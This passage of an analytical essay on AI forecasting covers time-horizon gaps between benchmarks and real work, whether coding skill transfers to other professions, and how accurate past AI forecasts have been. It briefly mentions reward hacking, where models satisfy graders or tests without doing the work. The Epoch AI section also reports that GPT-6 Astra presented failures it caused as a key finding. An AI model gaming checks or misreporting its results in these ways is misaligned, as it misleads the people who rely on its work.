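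Other selection effects may make the agents look more capable than they are. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise success rates even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers also keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail at them, so the success rate for all tasks of two to four hours is probably below 46%. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier can't determine, and those may well be the messiest.

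Some tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. A researcher can ask for a result that doesn't exist, or change the goal halfway through. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but everyday work still includes them. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks could not succeed without help, the same calculation for the remaining tasks would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, 2.7 times as long as before. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about twelvefold.

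A comparison with humans would help here. When METR measured its experts by the method it uses for models, they got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which is artificially low. OpenAI's researchers might also need a correction or clarification on many of the tasks they delegate if they did the work themselves, but there is no matching figure for them.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so its internal horizon could be longer. But to close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would need a lead of about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals only about four months of progress. A difference between companies could therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

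The remaining objection in Naam's addendum is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best way to estimate a model's horizon. This objection makes little difference to the main ratio, because METR's own measurements also suggest an 80% horizon of around seven hours.

Together, the differences in units and the impossible tasks could account for nearly all of the gap, but only if both corrections are large. Even then, the warning to forecasters would still apply, because an Automated Coder has to replace engineers who know the company's code and who also get vague and sometimes impossible requests.

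### What the gap does to a forecast

If the gap stays the same size, real work follows the benchmark trend with the same delay for every milestone. A 33-fold gap is 5.04 doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A fivefold gap would mean a delay of about eight months.

Forecasters shouldn't automatically delay their dates to account for the gap between tests and real work, because some already allowed for it when they chose their targets. If the gap is 33-fold, Lifland's required horizon of 125 years corresponds to 3.8 years of real work, and Kokotajlo's of one work-year corresponds to about 61 hours, or a week and a half. Anyone who thinks AI must handle longer real tasks than these before a company can do without its coders should raise the target or add a delay, but not both. The uplift method doesn't need this correction because it doesn't use task length.

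If the gap widens, real work follows a slower trend, and its delay behind benchmark tasks grows over time. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach one work-year, starting in October 2026 from Naam's figures of 6.6 hours for benchmark tasks and 12 minutes for real work.

| Type of work | Doubling time | One work-year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 3.6 months | spring 2029 |
| Real work, constant gap | 3.6 months | autumn 2030 |
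| Real work, gap widens | 5 months | spring 2032 |
| Real work, gap widens | 7 months | mid-2034 |
| Real work, gap widens | 19 months | 2047 |

The growth in OpenAI's 50% horizon since March implies a doubling time of five months, while its 80% horizon implies 19 months. With a five-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap would grow to about 120-fold in two years.

Weak evidence suggests that the gap between benchmark results and everyday work may be widening. METR's latest doubling time implies 3.9-fold growth on benchmark tasks over the seven months from March to October, while OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could produce a difference of that size. A company could test whether the gap is widening by saving a few hundred of the tasks its staff delegate this winter and giving the same ones to each new model.

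## Does progress in coding carry over to other information work?

Forecasts of when AI will match accountants, lawyers or editors often start from the coding trend, because researchers have measured AI progress better in coding than in any other field. To extend that trend to other work, a forecaster has to judge why AI improved so quickly at coding and whether the same causes apply there.

### Why software came first

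Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt a model makes, and grading costs far more in some fields than in others. Grading 1,000 attempts costs a dollar or two of computer time if a program can test each one in a minute, but $50,000 if an accountant has to spend half an hour on each at $100 an hour.

Software also has unusually good records. Public projects keep every version of their code, often with tests and the discussions that led to each change. Law firms and hospitals keep their files confidential, and the files rarely show the reasons for decisions.

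In other work, judgments of quality may be slow or disputed. An investment recommendation can take five years to prove right, and even then it may have been right by luck. Two good editors can disagree about which draft is better. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

Developers can partly get round this with a rubric, a list written by an expert of what good work must contain, which another model uses to check answers. An example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, shows what such a rubric needs to include. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around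 the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

Checking for the deadline is easy once an expert has put it in the rubric, but the hard part is thinking of it. A rubric for Anna's condo is also little help with the next client's inheritance, unless the model learns a general habit of looking for problems the client didn't ask about. And a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the job well, as coding agents sometimes do with tests.

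Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to put in a benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Published trends therefore mostly cover the work for which training is most effective.

### Time horizons in other fields

When METR applied its time-horizon method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. For visual computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. (Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.)

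If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon reaches each level later. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. Visual computer use would therefore follow software by 19 to 24 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or by three to four years at seven months per doubling.

Computer use has improved since METR made that comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, so these model times don't show whether the gap in time horizons has shrunk.

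METR's comparison is good evidence that rapid growth isn't limited to software, but weak evidence about tasks that need judgement, because work in both fields has clear answers. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and a program can usually check whether a form contains the correct entries.

Task length may be the wrong measure for some kinds of work, since a time horizon only makes sense if longer jobs are harder for AI. OpenAI built its SWE-Lancer benchmark from paid freelance software jobs and found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs, and in METR's note on the subject, the author admits to not knowing why the expected correlation is missing.

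### METR's judgement tasks

Models fell short on both judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November update: designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, well short of a design that METR would want to run. In that case, the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing METR could use.

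A company gains little from designs that nobody can use, but the improvement matters more to a forecaster because it occurred on a task where training by trial and error is difficult. Still, two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR (2026) had already used a benchmark of conceptual reasoning, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, to test how well Claude Mythos 5.1 judges arguments when it assessed the model in September. Another of its tasks, Sunlight, has an agent do open-ended research and write a report. Results from such tests are hard to interpret because argument quality has no answer key. A low score can mean that the model reasons badly or that its standards differ from those of the people it is compared with.

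### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs to the standard it applies to people. According to *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each score is the share of Epoch AI's criteria that the work meets, and a score of 100% means the organisation would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

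The models Hong tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

Even with a score of 65%, the models may be less than two thirds of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement.

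All of this work would have needed revision, so a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. Like the software tasks in SWE-CoWork, it counts as finished only if it meets every requirement, so finished work could remain rare for years and then become common quite suddenly.

Basic chart-making has already crossed that threshold. Epoch AI dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates this step. The test's average score is a poor measure of progress because the test loses tasks as soon as AI masters them.

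The test is small, and a research organisation is an unusual workplace, but AI developers are unlikely to have trained their models on Epoch AI's house style or research plans. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI. The AI failed all of them, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Tests built from professional work

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* cover a wider range of professions. Mercor recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, and its experts write the tasks with industry partners. In one benchmark, agents do multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using Google's office software. Others cover accounting and software engineering.

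In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis chose their fields differently. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few industries that can earn a high return on the best models. So they test 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. They wrote the tasks with 14 specialised data companies.

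Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a broader test of popular models, using tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader quotes its results in a comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, but only for models from 2025.

| Test | Work covered | Best score |
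|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | banking, corporate law, consulting | 75.5% |
| APEX-SWE | software engineering | 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | accounting | 61.8% |
| Berkeley study | more than 50 industries | below 25% |
| GDPx | 11 high-value fields | 12% |
| GDPx, finance and law only | finance, law | 0% for almost every model |
| Remote Labor Index (2025) | freelance projects | 2.5% |

Legal work appears in both the highest score and the zero, mainly because of how benchmark developers chose their tasks. Kan and colleagues describe how hard it is to write finance tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, and METR notes that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. A low score on such a test is partly a result of its design. It shows that AI still can't do some legal work, but not how much of a lawyer's week that work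 takes up.

OpenAI's GDPval is still the most popular general test of office work in model announcements, but Kan and colleagues consider its tasks inadequate for today's models because it dates from September 2025, when agents barely existed. Kan and colleagues' own totals also need careful interpretation, because safety filters block some models from answering questions in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

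Comparing one model's scores on tests from the same company removes some of these differences. On Mercor's benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% in banking, law and consulting, 67.6% in software and 61.8% in accounting, give or take four to six points. These scores give no sign that software is far ahead of other professions, but the tests may not be equally hard.

In the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% of failures were due to work below professional standard and another 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that agents also rarely met professional standards on a Scale AI benchmark. An agent can fix a malformed file by opening it to see what is wrong, but to fix substandard work it has to know the profession's standard.

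### The case that skill carries over

Learning to code may teach a model habits that are useful in any office work, such as dividing a goal into steps, keeping track of what has failed and checking the result. A good coding agent can also do much other work by writing programs, for instance to reconcile two sets of accounts. If AI makes software cheap to produce, developers can build realistic simulated workplaces, where models practise the work of other professions, much faster than they can now.

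METR's trends across fields support this view, though mostly for work with checkable answers. The improvement in evaluation design and Fable 5.1's success with Epoch AI's charts are more relevant evidence, because models improved at both tasks even though neither looks like one that a developer would have trained for specifically.

### The case that each field needs its own data

Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated since 2024 on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted. If coding skill carried over fully, progress on other work should have accelerated just as much, but Epoch AI warned that this may not be true of work that is harder to verify.

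The GDPx results also suggest that models are strong in the areas their developers trained them for. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and tasks related to AI self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon in software and biology (its lead in biology is probably due to weaker safety filters). Models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses. General ability clearly matters, since the same few developers are near the top overall, but if it alone determined the results, one model would lead almost everywhere.

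Skills may not even carry over fully to similar tasks. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information online. On an extended version that Mercor wrote with new questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score dropped from 86.6% to 73%, Claude Opus 5.5's from 88.5% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 85.8% to 48.2%. Mercor's questions may be harder. But the three models scored within three points of each other on the public questions and up to 25 points apart on the extended version, which suggests that the public scores had stopped measuring the underlying skill well.

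Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI are also evidence for this view, since developers would have little reason to pay experts in law and tax through them if coding practice were enough. Developers can therefore buy some of the missing data, though this works best for tasks an expert can grade today. If a task's true result takes five years to arrive, a developer who starts now will get one round of feedback by the end of 2031.

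The evidence suggests that progress in coding partly carries over to other information work. Models are improving at work that nobody seems to have trained them for, but their abilities are uneven enough that a coding score is a poor guide to how well they will do a particular job.

### What each view predicts for 2031

If coding skill carries over, other fields should improve at about the same rate as software, each with its own delay. If every field needs its own data, some will also improve more slowly. The table compares these possibilities for November 2031, starting from a 40-hour horizon for software in November 2026. The 12-month doubling time illustrates slow growth, because no one has measured a rate for work that depends on judgement.

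| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (level with software) | 2,000 work-years | 7.6 work-years | 0.6 work-years |
| 24 minutes (100 times shorter) | 21 work-years | 150 hours | 13 hours |
| 2.4 minutes (1,000 times shorter) | 2 work-years | 15 hours | 77 minutes |

At the fastest rate, even a field where AI starts 1,000 times behind coding would by 2031 reach tasks that take a person two work-years. Poor results today are therefore a weak argument against broad automation by then. A sceptic needs to show that AI is improving more slowly in other fields. If the length of task it can do doubled every 12 months, for example, a field that starts at 24 minutes wouldn't reach a work-year until 2039.

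If coding progress keeps its present pace and carries over to other work, most well-equipped employers would have AI capable of nearly all their computer work by 2031. If it doesn't carry over, AI would match people in software, mathematics and the professions with the most money to spend on training data, perhaps including much of finance and law, but would remain unreliable where data is private, results take years or experts disagree. An insurance office might then have excellent AI for its software but still need experienced people to settle unusual claims.

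Repeatedly testing AI on work that developers haven't targeted would help distinguish the two. If Epoch AI kept its current tasks and scores for graphic design and research planning rose as fast as those for coding, the case for carry-over would be much stronger.

### Adoption and employment as evidence

*The Epoch Brief* reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest this may be partly because someone still has to check and correct the work AI leaves unfinished.

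Employment in offices and call centres is weak evidence of what AI can do. A company may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, even if today's models can't. Another may keep its staff for years after a model could replace them, because its contracts, software or customers require a person.

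## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. The early forecasts were mostly individuals' impressions of when machines would match general human ability. Since 2021, forecasters have also predicted exact figures, such as the best score on a mathematics test a year later, so we can measure how wrong they were.

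### The famous misses

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1985, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules from human specialists to one narrow subject. Simon and Allen Newell had also forecast in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after that forecast. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

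Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists is more useful to forecasters today, because he was right about much of the technology. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI helps read many scans, but hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his statement had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also decide which scans patients need, discuss the findings with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

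In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as everyone else, and recent predictions closely resembled those that had already failed. An expert's date therefore deserves little trust if no measured trend supports it.

The same record is poor evidence that AI always arrives later than people forecast. People repeat Simon's forecast because it was so wrong, while overcautious forecasts are less famous. In 1997, for example, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. Even a complete record would be skewed, because a forecast of human-level AI that is too late can't be proved wrong until the AI arrives. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people had each forecast a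 different year for it, from 1980 to 2079, and that the right answer was 2030. Half of them would be too early and about half too late, but anyone who graded them in 2012 would find 32 failures, all too early.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Short forecasts with exact answers avoid that problem. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. His *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compared the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. The forecasters had thought scores this high were very unlikely on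 both benchmarks.

The forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks. AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool it.

The MATH forecasters had expected just over 50% by 2025, so progress they expected to take four years took less than one. Their website limited how wide a range they could give, but that explains only part of the error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 score without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

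The size of the miss was partly due to chance, though, because the record-breaking result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Forecasters did better in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH score of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and an MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The paid forecasters improved on MATH but again missed MMLU badly, in the same direction as before.

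A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
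| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four forecasts were poor, but the errors are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

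By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result | Forecasters were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
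| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too bold |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too cautious |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too cautious |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too cautious |
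| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | too bold |

The starting revenue figure was a few months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, which few people expected, even in this unusually optimistic group.

### A story written in 2021

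Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", tells a story of AI's progress year by year. Such a story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but to write one, a forecaster has to work out how each year leads to the next.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions that Kokotajlo made for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or unclear, and seven wrong. The share fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact percentages mean little. But the technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, and where Kokotajlo was wrong about AI's abilities, he had generally underestimated them.

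Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Before ChatGPT existed, he predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, groups of AI agents that check one another's work, and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. He also expected many new chip factories by 2024 and a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps. The factories were delayed, and the split never happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the essay.

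He was sometimes right for the wrong reason. He had expected developers to create agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. This matters for anyone extending his method to 2031, because a correct date is weaker evidence of understanding if the forecaster was wrong about how it would happen.

Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that the essay predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and by his account there are already billions. Both have a point, because people can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a chip factory takes years to build.

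### Amodei's 90% and Anthropic's early 2027

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve months. By September 2025, the 90% forecast had not come true across the software industry. Google and Microsoft had reported that spring that AI was writing around 30% or less of their code. In October, Amodei said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers.

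Anthropic's securities filing gives a figure of over 90% for September 2026, a year after the deadline, although the company may well have reached that level earlier. The forecast was therefore roughly right for Anthropic itself, though how late it was depends on how one counts code, and it was much too early for everyone else. It also sounded more dramatic than it was, since Anthropic's engineers now direct and review the code that AI writes.

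According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made another forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. The forecast period ends in a few months. The forecast will be hard to grade, because a system could reach that level in mathematics well before it did in biology.

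### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra is a skilled forecaster who came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, but a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 already looked far too low by early March. It gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra's post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

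METR's November figure of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts. January's forecast of 24 hours was too low by about 0.7 doublings, but the revised forecast of 100 hours has so far been further off, too high by about 1.3 doublings. METR had changed its tasks by November and has yet to publish horizons for the newest models, so that gap could still close.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of doing five of them by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance of doing five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked them in mid-August:

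- **80% tasks:** AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute video seemed within reach. Whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party was unclear.
- **20% tasks:** AI had arguably produced the mathematics for a paper in a top journal, though several people doubted it could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper. It had not planned a wedding, matched a top player at the game *Slay the Spire 2*, made a festival-quality short film or written an excellent text adventure.

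If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, about four tasks in the first group and one in the second should be achieved by December. In August, the count was about three and one. Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count also fits forecasts that were about right, and both groups contain too few tasks to tell which is true.

One bad input threw off an older forecast by Cotra, a 2020 estimate of when developers could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the AI 2027 grading, finds that Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the actual one 243-fold. The 30% figure came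 mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

### How closely reality has followed *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario also gives many figures for specific dates, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared with what happened in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, with 1x meaning as fast as in the scenario.

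In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late. Coding scores were much further behind. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

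A preliminary update in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. A pace can be converted into a date:

$$\text{new date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{date in the scenario} - \text{April 2025}}{\text{pace}}$$

Full automation of coding comes about 21 months into the scenario. At 65% of the pace, it would take 32 months.

| Pace | Basis | Coding fully automated |
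|---|---|---|
| 17% | AI's speed-up of software research only, February | mid-2035 |
| 65% | overall, February | December 2027 |
| 75% | overall, July | August 2027 |
| 90% | top of the August range | March 2027 |

The first row comes from an objection on the blog Second Thoughts. The graders estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point, and the overall 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Much of the shortfall in the speed-up arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The 17% figure is therefore a bad guide to the date, but the objection is right that an average of many measures can be close to the forecast while the measure the scenario most depends on is far behind.

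The rise from 65% to 75% is also less impressive than it seems. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would already have given 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that method worse. For the August range, they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, because they were old. They are grading their own scenario, though they publish the spreadsheet.

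Other predictions for mid-2026 were wrong. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading developers' security was worse than in the scenario. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, at least as measured by surveys. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months. The forecasters now estimate seven.

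The result was very different in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given such a result less than a 4% chance in August.

The measure that was furthest behind in February appeared to be ahead by November. Some of that change is real, but the two estimates come from different kinds of evidence. At 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range for the total acceleration, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2x, and the five-month lead would probably disappear. A five-month lead on one measure also doesn't mean that revenue, security or public attention is ahead.

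### How the authors' own dates moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 during most of the writing, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely year for some of the milestones, but thought the events would probably come later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing that most likely year with a later median and reporting the difference as a delay. The authors did push their forecasts back in 2025, but by less than the headlines implied.

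The table shows the medians for coding automation, with the nearest equivalent where the milestone was different.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (start of the intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | by the end of 2027 |

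The last row follows from their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, since such a system must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

Only some of these changes reflect news about AI. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. In November he moved it to 2035 after early results from a new model. The shift in April 2026 had more to do with events, including faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which by February was earning $2.5 billion a year. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, which by itself makes the dates earlier.

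Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018, 52 years away, to 2027 by the end of 2022, less than five years away. For the next three years the date receded about as fast as time passed, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, still nearly five years away. A sceptic might compare these revisions with the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found, in which human-level AI is always about 20 years away. But over the long run Kokotajlo's date has come much closer, and it has done so again since January 2026.

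In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that beats experts at almost all mental work was still 2035. By November, he and his colleagues each gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A median that can move by around seven years in ten months is imprecise, even if every revision was reasonable. Anyone who plans around a published date should expect it to change again, possibly by years.

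### Are benchmark forecasts too cautious and practical forecasts too bold?

In much of this record, AI improved at tests faster than forecasters expected but changed the world more slowly. The MATH and olympiad forecasts were too cautious, while Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code and Kokotajlo's about chip factories were too bold. Predictions about self-driving cars have also been too optimistic. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk promised full autonomy within about a year.

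Open Philanthropy (2023) examined forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament that began before the current boom. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that it could be chance.

This is better evidence than a collection of memorable examples because the questions were fixed in advance. It is still limited, since some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI, and most questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

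Newer evidence contradicts both halves of the pattern. The 2025 survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated benchmark scores on SWE-bench Verified. *2025 in AI predictions* records a public prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. It cites a top score of 37.2%.

METR's time horizons provide the clearest example of fast progress that didn't arrive on time. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's later task suite. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years.

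Progress then sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the date Greenblatt had considered plausible, and METR now puts the doubling time at about 110 days. Redwood Research describes another forecast that was too cautious. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as those on METR's suite, but in 2026 the ratio seemed to be about 20.

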